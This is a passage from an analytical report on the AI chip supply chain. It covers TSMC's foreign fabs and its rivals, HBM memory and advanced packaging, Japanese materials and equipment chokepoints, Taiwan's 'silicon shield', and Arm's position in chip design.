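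The American fabs seem to work well, but they are expensive. Wei said in January, without giving a figure, that their defect density was almost equal to Taiwan's, which answers an old doubt about whether TSMC could repeat its results abroad. The Arizona subsidiary's profit fell from NT$4.2 billion to NT$41 million in one quarter of 2025, Taiwan News reported, while TSMC was preparing its second fab there. TSMC expects its overseas fabs to cut its gross margin by nearly two percentage points in 2026 and by three to four in later years. Focus Taiwan's *TSMC raises 2026 sales growth forecast to 44%, leaves capex unchanged* (2026) implies revenue of about $176 billion this year, so two points of margin would be about $3.5 billion.

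TSMC is building about 20 fabs, 13 in Taiwan and five or six abroad. In July it raised its planned investment in Arizona by $100 billion to $265 billion, but its chief executive, C.C. Wei, declined to give a schedule. Before that increase, the company said that Arizona would have around 30% of its capacity for 2-nanometre and newer chips once the cluster there is complete. The final share could now be higher if plans for Taiwan do not grow as fast.

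Shortages are driving much of this expansion. TSMC used to stop adding capacity to a chip generation once it had reached its target, but it is now adding more for 3-nanometre chips, according to TrendForce's *TSMC N3 Tightens on AI Demand* (2026). It is also considering Texas as a location and talking to Terafab, a chip factory project of Elon Musk's companies Tesla and SpaceX. Wei insists that TSMC would have to run any fab they built together.

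### Samsung, Intel and Rapidus

Samsung's foundry has a 2-nanometre process and is looking for customers. Farooqui (2026), in *Despite uptick, Samsung foundry revenue remained far behind TSMC in Q2 2026*, reports significant new orders this year. But Samsung's share of the foundry market fell from 12.4% in early 2023 to 5.9% in the second quarter of 2026, according to 聯合新聞網's *中芯進逼三星搶當晶圓二哥 全球排名恐將洗牌* (2026). Some of its new advanced work is for base dies, the chips at the bottom of an HBM stack, which are much smaller than accelerators. Samsung's own memory division is a customer for them.

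Samsung does not publish its yields. Press reports in late 2025 put the yield of its 2-nanometre phone processor at about half. Under the simple formula, a die eight times as large would have that yield raised to the eighth power, which is 0.4%, or one flawless die in 256. This estimate is too pessimistic, because spare circuits would save some dies, some phone chips fail for reasons unrelated to random defects, and Samsung has had time to improve. Even so, a foundry with that record in phone chips would not be ready to make Rubin.

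Samsung still has few AI customers. Groq, an American company whose chips run trained AI models, chose Samsung's 4-nanometre process in 2023. In July 2025 Tesla agreed to pay Samsung about $16.5 billion through 2033 to make its next AI chip in Taylor, Texas. That is about $2 billion a year, or roughly 1% of TSMC's expected revenue for 2026. If Samsung delivers the Tesla chip on time and in quantity, it will be the best evidence so far that Samsung can make advanced AI processors for other companies.

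Intel's 18A process belongs to the same generation, and Intel uses it for a laptop processor. In 2024, before production began, the company said that 18A had fewer than 0.4 defects per square centimetre. That limit equals four per 1,000 square millimetres, the worst case in the cost table. By late 2025 Intel described its yields as good enough to supply the laptop chip but not to earn normal margins. Intel has made large server chips for many years, but it has less experience making chips for other companies. TSMC made Intel's own AI accelerator, Gaudi 3.

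Intel has strong political support. The US government took a stake of about 10% in August 2025, and Nvidia announced a $5 billion investment a month later without promising to use Intel's fabs. On TSMC's January call, an analyst said President Trump had mentioned Nvidia and Apple as possible partners for Intel. Wei called Intel "formidable" but said money was not enough. By his timetable, a customer that chose Intel in 2026 would reach large-scale production between 2029 and 2031. Intel may win packaging business sooner, because TSMC is short of packaging capacity and Wei says he welcomes the help.

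Rapidus is a Japanese company that eight large firms set up in 2022 with government backing. It is developing a 2-nanometre process with IBM, announced its first working transistors in July 2025 and aims for mass production in 2027. Tenstorrent, which designs AI chips, has agreed to work with it. Rapidus has no commercial product yet, so it has no commercial yield to compare with other chipmakers'. Japan's own chipmakers had stopped at about 40 nanometres, so Rapidus is trying to reach 2 nanometres without experience of the generations in between. TSMC's second fab in Kumamoto is a more likely source of Japanese-made AI chips before 2030, but it would leave Japan dependent on a Taiwanese company.

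For the next two or three years, Samsung and Intel could make some smaller AI chips and perhaps a few large ones, but neither could replace TSMC. The shortage helps them in the longer term. Wei expects strong demand until 2029 or 2030, and customers that TSMC cannot supply have good reason to pay a rival to make their chips while it gains experience.

### What Taiwan needs from abroad

TSMC's fabs need Dutch scanners, American deposition and etching tools, and Japanese resist and mask blanks. The shortage of scanners seems to affect TSMC less than other chipmakers. In July its chief financial officer, Wendell Huang, said he expected no bottlenecks, because TSMC plans its purchases with toolmakers well in advance.

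Energy is a more serious weakness. Taiwan imports about 97% of its energy, and TSMC used around 10% of the island's electricity in 2023, according to Maremonti. When an analyst asked Wei in January about power for AI data centres, he said he worried about electricity in Taiwan first.

The United States and Israel attacked Iran on 28 February 2026, and in mid-March Iran blockaded the Strait of Hormuz, which had carried a fifth of the world's oil and liquefied natural gas. Qatar, which ships through the strait, produces a third of the world's helium, which fabs use for cooling and to prevent contamination. TSMC warned in April that higher gas prices could reduce its profit, but its gross margin rose from 66.2% to 67.7% in the second quarter. TSMC can absorb a rise in prices, but its margins would not protect it if the gas stopped arriving.

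Taiwan also depends on foreign customers. North American companies provided about three-quarters of TSMC's revenue in 2025, and foreign investors own most of its shares. A Taiwanese government that withheld AI chips to put pressure on Washington would cut off much of its largest company's income and threaten the country it relies on for weapons.

### The silicon shield

Many people in Taiwan and abroad argue that chipmaking protects the island from attack, an idea known as the "silicon shield". In one version, explained by Maremonti, a war would do such damage to China's technology industry, which relies on Taiwanese chips, that Beijing has a strong reason not to start one. In the other, Washington would be more willing to defend the island because the United States needs its factories. Taiwanese officials appeal more broadly to every customer. *Taiwan at the Core* (Tung, 2026), a handbook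 by Taiwan's representative in Singapore, describes global supply chain resilience as inseparable from peace in the Taiwan Strait.

The argument that China's need for Taiwanese chips deters it from attacking Taiwan has weakened. Maremonti cites a fall in China's share of Taiwanese chips from over 61% in 2020 to 53.8% in 2023. If these are shares of Taiwan's exports, they are poor evidence, because China's share would also fall if other countries bought more. American export controls are a better reason for doubt. They already keep most advanced AI chips made in Taiwan out of China, so losing Taiwan's fabs would hurt American AI companies far more than Chinese ones. China would still lose the Taiwanese chips it uses in phones, computers and cars, which would hurt it badly, but that dependence is not new.

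Beijing may also accept heavy losses because it regards Taiwan as a matter of sovereignty. Russia invaded Ukraine in 2022 even though Europe was the main market for its gas. The argument also accounts poorly for a blockade, because China could stop Taiwan's fuel imports without damaging any fabs and lift the blockade when it had what it wanted.

The shield does remove one motive for war. Captured fabs would soon stop running without foreign supplies, so China would gain little production by seizing them.

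Chips cannot be the original reason for American support, because the US law that commits Washington to supplying Taiwan with defensive weapons dates from 1979, eight years before TSMC existed. Chips may have strengthened that support since. But the peace is weak evidence for either version of the argument, because it also held for decades before Taiwan had an important chip industry.

### What factories abroad would change

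The new American fabs mostly affect the argument that Washington would defend Taiwan to protect its chip supply. TSMC's Arizona fabs give American customers another source but don't change China's need for ordinary Taiwanese chips. If Arizona had 30% of TSMC's newest capacity and Taiwan stopped producing, the United States would still lose most of its supply. But 30% might be enough for the armed forces and the largest AI companies, and a president deciding whether to defend Taiwan might care more about them than about the whole market. Washington also has its own reasons to want the fabs, which were part of its tariff deal with Taipei.

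The share of new AI accelerators that manufacturers could finish without any step in Taiwan is a better measure of this change than investment totals or numbers of fabs. The planned buildings vary in size, some are for packaging, and many have no date. That share is close to zero today, since Rubin's silicon comes only from Taiwan. The Arizona fab makes 4-nanometre wafers, but in January TSMC was still applying for permits to build its first advanced packaging plant there.

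TSMC's 3-nanometre process started in Taiwan at the end of 2022 and will start abroad in the third quarter of 2027, almost five years later. For the 2-nanometre process, the delay could be a little over two years, if the third Arizona fab opens early in 2028. Taiwan's government can lengthen such delays, because it restricts which processes TSMC may take abroad.

Taiwan would lose much of its leverage over the United States if TSMC started a new process in Arizona in the same year as in Taiwan, and if engineers in Arizona could solve its problems without help from the company's research centre in Hsinchu. TSMC itself might be stronger than ever, since it would still own the Arizona fabs, but those fabs would be subject to American law.

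## Memory and packaging: South Korea, Taiwan and Japan

TSMC's fab in Arizona already makes some of Nvidia's silicon, but a processor cannot run a large AI model without high-bandwidth memory (HBM), most of which comes from South Korea, and a package that connects the two, which nearly always comes from Taiwan. Buyers could not get enough of either in 2026. New factories should ease these shortages from about 2028, so a supplier's importance this year does not reliably show how hard it is to replace.

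### Why accelerators need stacked memory

A trained model is a very large set of numbers, called parameters, and an accelerator has to read them from memory each time it produces another piece of text. If a model has 100 billion parameters of one byte each, an accelerator that reads 8 terabytes a second can read them all 80 times a second, so one user can get at most 80 pieces of text a second. The accelerator can serve many users in the same pass, and many models use only some of their parameters each time, but memory speed still limits much of the work.

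Nvidia's Blackwell B200 reads at that speed from eight stacks of HBM3E. The bandwidth of each stack is the number of data connections multiplied by the speed of each one, divided by eight to turn bits into bytes:

1,024 connections × 8 gigabits a second ÷ 8 ≈ 1 terabyte a second

An ordinary server memory module has 64 data connections, and a processor would need more than 150 modules to match eight stacks of HBM. No circuit board could carry that many wires to one chip. HBM can have so many connections because it sits a few millimetres from the processor, on a layer with much finer wiring.

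HBM4 doubles the number of connections to 2,048. In January 2026 Nvidia announced a bandwidth of 22 terabytes a second for Rubin, also from eight stacks. That figure may have changed, because *需求是供应的两倍！SK海力士电话会* (董, 2026) cites later press reports that Nvidia lowered its bandwidth requirement to make HBM4 easier to supply.

### How manufacturers make a stack

1. A memory fab makes DRAM wafers. It also etches thousands of narrow holes into each die and fills them with copper, so that signals can travel vertically through the silicon.
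2. The manufacturer fixes the wafer to a temporary carrier and grinds down its back until the copper shows. A wafer about 775 micrometres thick ends up a few tens of micrometres thick, thinner than a sheet of paper.
3. Testers probe the dies, a saw cuts up the wafer, and the manufacturer discards the dies that fail.
4. A bonding machine stacks 8 or 12 dies on a base die, which manages the traffic between the stack and the processor. Tiny solder bumps join each layer to the next. SK Hynix melts all the bumps at once and then fills the gaps with a liquid compound, while Samsung and Micron put a film between the layers and press them together with heat.
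5. The manufacturer seals the stack in resin and tests it at high speed and temperature.

One bad joint can ruin a whole stack. If each layer joins correctly 99% of the time, about 89% of 12-layer stacks will work, but at 97% only about 69% will. Demand for taller stacks is therefore a much bigger problem for a supplier with mediocre bonding than for a good one.

HBM also uses a lot of silicon because the vertical connections take up space on each die and some dies and stacks fail. In 2024 Micron estimated that HBM3E used about three times as many wafers as the same amount of ordinary DDR5 memory.

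South Korea's SK Hynix has TSMC make the base dies for its HBM4 memory, so a stoppage in Taiwan would interrupt SK Hynix's HBM4 output too. Samsung makes its base dies in its own foundry.

### The three HBM suppliers

SK Hynix's lead in HBM is shrinking as customers move from HBM3E to HBM4. Between the first and second quarters of 2026, the company's share of HBM revenue fell from 58% to 50% while Samsung's rose from 21% to 33%, according to Counterpoint Research.

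Samsung may already have overtaken SK Hynix in HBM revenue. 권 (2026), in *삼성전자, 3분기 HBM 매출서 SK하이닉스 추월 전망…번스타인 분석*, reports that Bernstein, an American research firm, estimated Samsung's third-quarter HBM revenue at $8.7 billion, up 33% from the second quarter, and SK Hynix's at $7.6 billion, up 11%. Bernstein based these estimates on South Korean export statistics for the provinces where each company operates.

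Those growth rates imply that the two companies were almost level in the second quarter, but Counterpoint put them 17 percentage points apart. If Counterpoint's shares are right, the same growth would leave SK Hynix well ahead. Whether Samsung has overtaken SK Hynix therefore depends on whose starting figures are right. The Swiss bank UBS expects Samsung to ship 41% of HBM in 2027, measured by storage capacity, and SK Hynix 39%.

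| Company | Country | HBM revenue, second quarter of 2026 | HBM4 in 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| SK Hynix | South Korea | 50% | Large shipments from the third quarter; expected to overtake its HBM3E in the fourth |
| Samsung | South Korea | 33% | Mass shipments since February |
| Micron | United States | 18% | In production |

Even an experienced memory maker can take a long time to satisfy a customer. Samsung announced a 12-layer HBM3E stack in February 2024, and Nvidia reportedly approved it only in September 2025, about 19 months later. Samsung's share of HBM shipments fell from 41% to 17% in the year to the second quarter of 2025. SemiMedia attributes the fall to restrictions on exports to China, but the long wait for Nvidia's approval must have contributed too.

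TrendForce found in June 2026 that problems with data signals had delayed customers' approval of SK Hynix's HBM4, according to 권. SK Hynix has since said that its HBM4 yield is above target and that it has raised the target, according to 권 and 박 (2026) in *SK하이닉스 "2029년까지 D램·HBM 완판…5년 넘는 계약도 요청"*. The company has not published the yield.

Customers can thus move between the two Korean companies, though only slowly. According to *Governing AI in the Shadow of Giants* (Draudt-Véjares and Lee, 2026), Samsung passed Google's test of HBM4 for its TPUs in December 2025 and won orders for 2026 more than three times as large as before. The paper argues that South Korea's position in the AI supply chain is hard to replace, which for HBM is true of the country as a whole but not of either company.

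Moving to Micron would be much harder because it would have to expand its output about five and a half times to replace the other two, and it makes most of its advanced memory in Taiwan and Japan. Chinese manufacturers are trying to become a fourth source.

### The 2026 memory shortage

The shortage began with AI but soon spread to nearly everything that uses memory. HBM has been sold out since 2023, according to Asia Business Daily's *SK Hynix* (2025), and manufacturers gave it priority. In October 2025 SK Hynix told investors that prioritizing HBM was limiting the supply of ordinary memory, according to The Korea Times' *SK hynix's memory chips sold out through next year upon strong demand* (2025).

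HBM was then only about 20% of SK Hynix's DRAM shipments. If shipments are measured by storage capacity, and HBM needs three times as many wafers as other DRAM for the same capacity, HBM was already using over 40% of the company's DRAM wafers.

AI data centres then began to need much more ordinary memory too. ITHome's *Counterpoint：三季度全球 DRAM 营收逼近 2000 亿美元* (2026) reports Counterpoint's explanation that systems that carry out long tasks on their own depend more on central processors. Data centres have gone from one central processor for every four accelerators to one for every two, and each central processor in a Vera Rubin rack has 1.5 terabytes of memory, nearly three times as much as in the previous generation.

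The contract price of a common 16-gigabit DDR5 chip rose from $8.70 in October 2025 to $48 in September 2026, according to TechRadar's *Memory price skyrockets*. DRAM revenue in the third quarter was 369% higher than a year earlier, while the quantity shipped grew by only about 4% in the quarter. Phone and PC shipments fell by about 20%. Samsung made a record operating profit even though its phone division lost money.

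HBM prices rose more slowly, probably because manufacturers negotiate them with large customers a year ahead. SK Hynix had settled its 2026 contracts by October 2025, just before prices rose sharply. By mid-2026, HBM cost about as much as ordinary DRAM of the same capacity, according to TechInsights' *DRAM Market Update Q2 2026* (2026).

HBM uses three times as much wafer per gigabit as ordinary memory, so it brings in less per wafer unless its price is at least three times as high. Counterpoint put the average DRAM price at $1.90 a gigabit in the third quarter and said HBM4 was heading for $4. At $4, HBM4 brings in as much per wafer as ordinary memory at $1.33, before the extra cost of stacking. SK Hynix moved some capacity to ordinary server and phone memory when its HBM4 was late, and these prices suggest it lost little by doing so.

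AI companies therefore have to pay more to keep manufacturers interested in HBM. SK Hynix's chief financial officer, Kim Woo-hyun, said the company had agreed 2027 prices and volumes with its main customers, and that the gap in profitability between HBM and ordinary DRAM would narrow considerably (박, 2026, *SK하이닉스 "내년 HBM 가격·물량 협의 완료…HBM4 가치 반영"*). At $4 a gigabit, Rubin's 288 gigabytes of HBM would cost about $9,200. Using the earlier illustrative figures, that is more than six times the $1,390 cost of two flawless processor dies at a defect density of one per 1,000 square millimetres.

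Memory makers now allocate much of their supply through long-term contracts. SK Hynix has signed agreements with 14 large customers, up from 10 a quarter earlier, and says its DRAM and HBM are in effect sold out through 2029, according to Korea JoongAng Daily's *SK hynix says DRAM, HBM booked through 2029 as profit soars* (2026). The agreements usually last five years, keep the price within an agreed range and require deposits. They cover more than half of the company's capacity for 2027 and 2028. Smaller buyers, who cannot commit to purchases five years ahead, compete for the rest.

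The contracts also slow price rises. TrendForce estimated in December that price caps covered nearly half of DRAM purchases. TrendForce expected ordinary DRAM contract prices to rise by 10–15% in the fourth quarter, and by 15–20% with HBM included, according to UDN's *TrendForce：北美CSP追加訂單驅動 第3季DRAM產業營收季增24.5%* (2026). This implies that HBM prices have begun to rise faster than ordinary DRAM prices.

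董 reports that some customers are responding by moving from 12-layer stacks to 8-layer ones, and that SK Hynix sees this as a way to build more accelerators when requests are more than double its supply. The same number of memory dies makes 50% more 8-layer stacks than 12-layer ones. Each stack holds a third less with the same dies, but higher-capacity dies could make up much of the difference. An 8-layer stack of 32-gigabit dies holds 32 gigabytes, compared with 36 for the current 12-layer stack of 24-gigabit dies.

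SK hynix (2026) expects demand to exceed supply through 2030, a forecast that benefits the company because customers who expect a long shortage sign longer contracts. Counterpoint independently forecasts that major new fabs will not start producing until 2028. Memory makers are also wary of building too much. SK hynix is building the shells of new fabs early but plans to open clean rooms in stages and install equipment only as demand requires.

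### How CoWoS joins the parts

TSMC's CoWoS, short for "chip on wafer on substrate", is the standard way of packaging the largest accelerators.

1. TSMC makes an interposer, a thin layer with very fine wiring that sits under the chips. Older versions use a single piece of silicon. Blackwell and Rubin need a larger area, so TSMC embeds small silicon bridges in a resin layer instead.
2. A machine places the tested processor dies and HBM stacks on a wafer-sized sheet of interposers, and heat joins their solder bumps to it. This is the "chip on wafer" step.
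3. TSMC fills the gaps under the chips, moulds resin around them and grinds the top flat.
4. It exposes the connections on the underside, adds larger solder bumps and cuts the sheet into separate units.
5. It attaches each unit to a substrate, which spreads the connections out to a scale that a circuit board can handle, and adds a lid to carry away heat.

The manufacturer adds the expensive parts, the processors and eight memory stacks, at the second step. If a later step fails, it loses them all, so customers are reluctant to try an inexperienced packager.

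Large packages use up packaging capacity quickly. Two Rubin dies and eight memory stacks need an interposer of perhaps 2,800 square millimetres, and the earlier formula for dies per wafer gives about 12 interposers per wafer. A processor wafer with no defects would supply 32 accelerators and need nearly three CoWoS wafers, compared with a little over one for a processor wafer with 29 good dies. A foundry that improves its yield therefore needs more packaging capacity.

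### TSMC's capacity and the alternatives

TSMC does not publish its CoWoS capacity, and estimates differ. TrendForce puts it at just over 106,000 wafers a month in 2026, with a target of 227,000 in 2027, according to Tom's Hardware's *TSMC reportedly weighs 20% CoWoS price increase*. *TSMC CoWoS output reportedly to reach at least 200K wafers in 2027* (Chen, 2026) gives a minimum of 200,000 for 2027. Taiwanese press reports cited in TecnoAndroid's *TSMC CoWoS* (2026) put capacity at 130,000 at the end of 2026 and 260,000 at the end of 2028. Some of the difference may come from mixing yearly averages with year-end figures.

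All the estimates show very fast growth. By press estimates, TSMC could package about 35,000 wafers a month at the end of 2024, so its capacity has roughly tripled in two years. Packaging tools now take seven to nine months to arrive, and a packaging plant is simpler to build than a fab.

Nvidia and Apple still dominate TSMC's advanced production and packaging, according to *TSMC 3nm, 2nm, and CoWoS stay tight* (Chen, 2026). Amazon's chip designers have recently gained more 3-nanometre capacity. No public breakdown of CoWoS bookings exists, but Morgan Stanley estimated in 2025 that Nvidia would take about 60% of the 2026 total, with Broadcom and AMD far behind. TSMC is considering raising prices by up to 20%, according to Tom's Hardware, which would be a small rise compared with the increases in memory prices.

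Four companies offer alternatives.

**ASE**, which owns SPIL, does part of the CoWoS process for TSMC and has similar processes of its own. It is the easiest choice for a customer, but it does most of its advanced work in Taiwan, so it would not help if Taiwan stopped shipping.

Amkor has large plants in South Korea and is building one in Arizona that should start production in 2028. Nvidia has reserved capacity in both places.

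**Intel** uses a different design called EMIB-T, which sets small silicon bridges into the substrate instead of using an interposer. The design suits the custom chips of companies such as Google and Amazon. Taiwanese analysts estimate that Intel will have capacity equivalent to 15,000–20,000 CoWoS wafers a month in 2027 and 40,000–45,000 in 2028, according to TecnoAndroid. By the end of 2028, that would be about a seventh of Intel's and TSMC's combined capacity.

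**Samsung** is the only company that can make the processor, the HBM and the package. It has won few outside orders for large AI packages, for much the same reasons that its foundry has won few outside customers.

TSMC's chief executive, C.C. Wei, said in July that CoWoS capacity was "extremely tight" (Wang 2026, *TSMC's CoWoS capacity remains 'extremely tight' as OSAT partners ramp expansion*). To expand its supply, TSMC signed a five-year, $2 billion contract in autumn 2026 for GlobalFoundries to make silicon interposers in the United States, with output due to grow from the first half of 2028. GlobalFoundries does not make the most advanced chips, so the contract suggests that interposers do not need an advanced fab.

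All of TSMC's own packaging capacity is currently in Taiwan, so the company flies wafers there from Arizona for packaging. From 2028, American customers could probably have some accelerators packaged outside Taiwan, but to move a chip designed for CoWoS to Intel's process, the designer would have to redesign and retest the package, which would probably take a year or more.

### Film, glass cloth and substrates

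Every one of these packaging methods needs a substrate, and the best substrates need two Japanese materials.

The insulating film between a substrate's copper layers comes almost entirely from Ajinomoto, a Japanese food company that developed it in the 1990s from its work on amino acid chemistry. The film is known as ABF, for Ajinomoto Build-up Film. Substrate makers press a sheet onto the board, drill tiny holes in it with a laser, plate it with copper and repeat for each layer. Sekisui Chemical, the main alternative, is also Japanese. A newcomer would have to spend years matching how the film flows, hardens and holds copper in each substrate maker's process, and has little reason to do so because the film makes up a tiny part of an accelerator's cost.

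The glass cloth strengthens the core of the board. An ordinary circuit board expands several times as much as silicon when heated, so a large package can bend until its solder joints crack. Cloth made from low-expansion glass reduces the bending. Nittobo of Japan reportedly makes about 90% of the best grade. A shortage of this cloth spread beyond AI in 2025, and Nikkei reported in January 2026 that Apple had sent staff to Japan to secure supplies. Nittobo plans to open new capacity in 2027, and Taiwanese and Chinese manufacturers are trying to get their own versions approved.

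Japan's lead in the substrates themselves is smaller. Ibiden has long been Nvidia's main supplier, and Shinko Electric is another large Japanese producer. The state-backed fund that bought the photoresist maker JSR led the purchase of Shinko in 2025. But Unimicron, Kinsus and Nan Ya PCB in Taiwan, Samsung Electro-Mechanics in South Korea and AT&S in Austria also make advanced substrates. Nvidia's payments to several of these suppliers suggest that it is concerned about total capacity, since none of them has a capability the others lack.

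### Bonding, grinding and test machines

South Korean companies make many of the bonders, the machines that stack memory chips into HBM, used in the country. Hanmi Semiconductor was the main supplier to SK Hynix until March 2025, when SK Hynix also ordered from Hanwha Semitech, another Korean company. Korean newspapers reported that Hanmi then withdrew its service engineers from SK Hynix's plant and demanded higher prices. Within weeks SK Hynix had split its next order between the two companies, so Hanmi kept much of the business but failed to keep its rival out. ASMPT of Singapore also sells these bonders, and Samsung buys many from its own subsidiary, Semes.

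The Dutch company Besi leads in a newer method, hybrid bonding, which joins copper directly to copper without solder. It allows thinner stacks with more connections, and AMD already sells processors made this way. HBM makers have put off using it, partly because the HBM4 standard raised the allowed stack height slightly, which left room for solder. If later generations need hybrid bonding, Besi could become much more important. ASMPT and Hanmi are developing competing machines, and Applied Materials, which works with Besi, bought 9% of the company in 2025.

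Lin's data, from about 2021, show even higher concentration in two other categories. Austria's EV Group had 83% of tools for bonding and aligning whole wafers, and Germany's SUSS had 13%. These include machines that attach wafers to carriers for thinning. Lin suggests that these machines deserve more attention from policymakers. Singapore had 98% of integrated assembly tools, a category that excludes some of the machines Hanmi and Besi sell.

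Disco, a Japanese company, has most of the market for the machines that thin and saw wafers, and its main rival, Tokyo Seimitsu, is also Japanese. Manufacturers have to thin wafers to make HBM, though they could keep running the machines they already own if new sales stopped.

Testing has become a bottleneck because AI chips are so complex. Tom's Hardware reports that Blackwell takes three to four times as long to test as Nvidia's previous generation, and that Rubin could take up to seven times as long. At that upper limit, a test house would need seven times as many machines to maintain its output. Advantest of Japan and Teradyne of the United States make nearly all the advanced testers. Advantest leads in testers for HBM and accelerators, and customers switching between the two companies would have to rewrite their test programs.

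### Malaysia

Malaysia does about 13% of the world's chip packaging and testing, by its government's usual estimate, but most of that work is on simpler chips. The country is beginning to appear in the AI supply chain. Bernstein found that 22% of South Korea's HBM exports went to Malaysia in September 2026, and thought SK Hynix had sent most of them. Intel has a large packaging operation in Penang, so some of this memory may be for accelerators that use its EMIB technology, though export statistics cannot show that. AT&S also makes substrates in Malaysia.

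Governments have an interest in knowing where HBM is joined to processors, and Deloitte expects companies that do this work to face more demands to disclose its location and the packaging firm. Malaysia could lose a lot of business if it became a route for restricted chips. It has little power to withhold supply, though, because dozens of companies package chips there and their customers have plants in several other countries.

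### Which positions are chokepoints

To approve a new supplier, the buyer builds the supplier's part into test packages, then heats, cools and soaks them, often for 1,000 hours or 1,000 temperature cycles. The buyer then repeats the tests on parts from the production line, and a failure can send the supplier back to the start. Companies rarely publish how long approval takes, so the waiting times below are rough estimates for a company that already makes something similar.

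| Input | Established suppliers | Likely wait for a new supplier | Judgement |
|---|---|---|---|
| HBM | 3: SK Hynix, Samsung, Micron | 1½–2 years | Chokepoint for South Korea |
| Large AI packages | 5: TSMC, ASE, Amkor, Intel, Samsung | 1–2 years, with redesign | Shortage; Taiwan's hold weakens from 2028 |
| Insulating film | 2: Ajinomoto, Sekisui | 2 years or more | Chokepoint for Japan |
| Low-expansion glass cloth | 1 dominant (Nittobo), a few small ones | 1–2 years | Chokepoint now, probably weaker after 2027 |
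| Substrates | About 7 | About 1 year | Shortage |
| Solder bonders for HBM | 4: Hanmi, Hanwha Semitech, ASMPT, Semes | About 1 year | Not a chokepoint |
| Hybrid bonders | 1 leader (Besi), a few rivals | 1–2 years | Possible future chokepoint |
| Grinders and saws | 2 main ones: Disco, Tokyo Seimitsu | 1–2 years | Close to a chokepoint for Japan |
| Advanced testers | 2: Advantest, Teradyne | About 1 year | Partial; one supplier in each of two countries |
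| Assembly and test in Malaysia | Dozens | 6–12 months | Not a chokepoint |

South Korean HBM easily passes the first two tests for a chokepoint. The third is less clear because some designers do without HBM. Groq puts memory on the processor, which is very fast, but its first chip held only 230 megabytes, so the company needed hundreds of chips to run one large model. Other designers use the cheaper memory found in phones or graphics cards for some work. Most of that memory also comes from Samsung, SK Hynix and Micron, so a Korean refusal to sell would affect its supply too.

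Ajinomoto's insulating film is the clearest chokepoint in packaging, because CoWoS, Intel's bridges and ordinary processors all use it. It is little known, and the Japanese government has never restricted it. A stoppage would hurt Ajinomoto's customers far more than Ajinomoto, which earns most of its revenue from food.

The shortage makes the other positions stronger now than they will be later. Several other suppliers could do the work, but a customer that lost its substrate supplier today would find them all fully booked. That gives a supplier in Taiwan or Austria power over a buyer for a year or two. A government that wanted to use that power would have to act before the new plants opened, and doing so would give the customers paying for those plants even more reason to finish them.

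## Chip design outside the United States and China

Design suppliers mostly sell files and licenses, so a refusal to supply takes effect slowly. A company that has finished a chip's layout can keep ordering the chip from TSMC even after a dispute with the firm that licensed the processor core. Lin adds that software and licensed designs are easier to transfer and use than machines, which could make design harder for any country to control over the long term. These are good reasons to think design is the weakest of the foreign positions, but they apply to some companies more than others.

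Trade statistics are little help in checking this because countries publish too little detail on trade in services. Hillrichs and Wölfl left design out of their analysis of dependencies for that reason. The best evidence comes from company accounts and from a few cases in which a customer lost or nearly lost a supplier.

### The layers of design

| Layer | What it provides | Leaders | Main position outside the United States and China |
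|---|---|---|---|
| Instruction set | The list of commands that a processor understands | x86, from Intel and AMD (United States); Arm (Britain) | Arm |
| Licensed circuit blocks | Ready-made parts, such as processor cores and data links | Arm, Synopsys, Cadence | Arm |
| EDA software | Tools for turning code into a layout and checking it | Synopsys, Cadence | Siemens EDA |
| Architecture | The number of arithmetic units, the memory and the links between them | Nvidia, Google, AMD, Amazon | Israeli teams in US firms; small companies in South Korea, Japan and Europe |
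| Physical layout | The position of every transistor and wire | Nvidia and AMD for their own chips; Broadcom for cloud companies | MediaTek, Alchip and GUC (Taiwan) |
| Software for the chip | Programs that turn an AI model into commands for the chip | Nvidia's CUDA; Google's tools for its TPU | None of similar size |

Accelerators mostly use private instruction sets, which designers such as Nvidia and Google can change with each generation. Arm's instruction set matters for the central processors that prepare the accelerators' data and run the rest of the program.

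The last layer, software, is the hardest for a foreign company to enter. Programmers have written code for Nvidia's CUDA since 2007, and a new chip must either run that code or be good enough that customers will rewrite it. American control of this layer and of EDA is a large part of what Dylan calls structural power.

### Arm

Arm sells two main kinds of licence. Some customers license ready-made processor cores, as Amazon, Google and Microsoft do for their server processors. Others license only the instruction set and design their own cores, as Nvidia did for the Vera processor in its Rubin racks.

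Arm's share of servers has grown quickly. The company says that Arm-based processors made up more than 50% of deployments at the major cloud providers in 2025 and will pass 60% by the end of 2026, according to The Business Times' *Arm’s third-quarter revenue forecast above estimates but investors unimpressed* (2026). The share in 2024 was 15%, according to Zacks' *Arm Holdings' Q2 Earnings Call Centers on AGI CPU Expansion* (2026). Johnny Shen, chairman of the Taiwanese design company Alchip, says that Intel's and AMD's x86 processors still dominate the market. Both claims can be true because Arm counts only the largest cloud companies.

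If every Arm-based processor disappeared, AI compute would fall temporarily. Accelerators need a central processor, and although Nvidia also offers Rubin for x86 servers, Intel and AMD could not replace the missing processors immediately. If Arm-based chips make up 60% of the processors that large cloud companies install, x86 chips make up at most 40%, so Intel and AMD would have to sell those companies at least two and a half times as many as they do now. AMD could take over some of the TSMC capacity that Arm-based chips now use, but that would probably take a year or more.

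Arm alone could hardly cause such a stoppage, because its customers already have its designs and long contracts. Nvidia, for example, reportedly kept a 20-year licence when its attempt to buy Arm collapsed in 2022.

The closest thing to a real test is Arm's dispute with Qualcomm, the American phone-chip company. In October 2024 Arm threatened to cancel a licence that Qualcomm's processors depend on. Qualcomm kept selling its chips, and Arm withdrew the threat within months. Qualcomm had already sued Arm that April, alleging that Arm had not delivered everything their agreement required, and in December it added the threat to the case, according to Arm's *Annual Report and Consolidated Financial Statements* (2026). Qualcomm asked to stop paying royalties for up to five years, according to Asianet Newsable's *Qualcomm, Arm Reportedly Head Back To Court With Billions In Potential Royalties*.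 In October 2026 a jury in Delaware found that Arm had breached parts of the agreement and interfered in Qualcomm's dealings with Meta. The jury awarded only $2, and a judge has yet to settle the disputes over royalties and future terms.

A government order would be more serious, because Arm could then argue in court that the law had forced it to stop. Britain and the United States both have that power over sales to China. Arm says it needs export licences from them to sell certain fast processors there, and instead offers customers slower cores that fall below the legal limits. So far the restrictions have had no material effect on its business.

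The British and American governments could act on Arm directly, while the Japanese government would have to work through SoftBank, the Japanese investment group that controls the company and so has a say over its strategy. Arm's staff and assets are largely in Britain and the United States, its shares trade in New York, and Qualcomm could sue it in an American court.

Arm also began selling its own chips this year. In March, Arm (2026) announced a data-centre processor with up to 136 cores. Meta is its main partner and TSMC is the manufacturer. Arm expects $2 billion of sales over the two financial years to March 2028, and the first commercial deliveries should come in early 2027.

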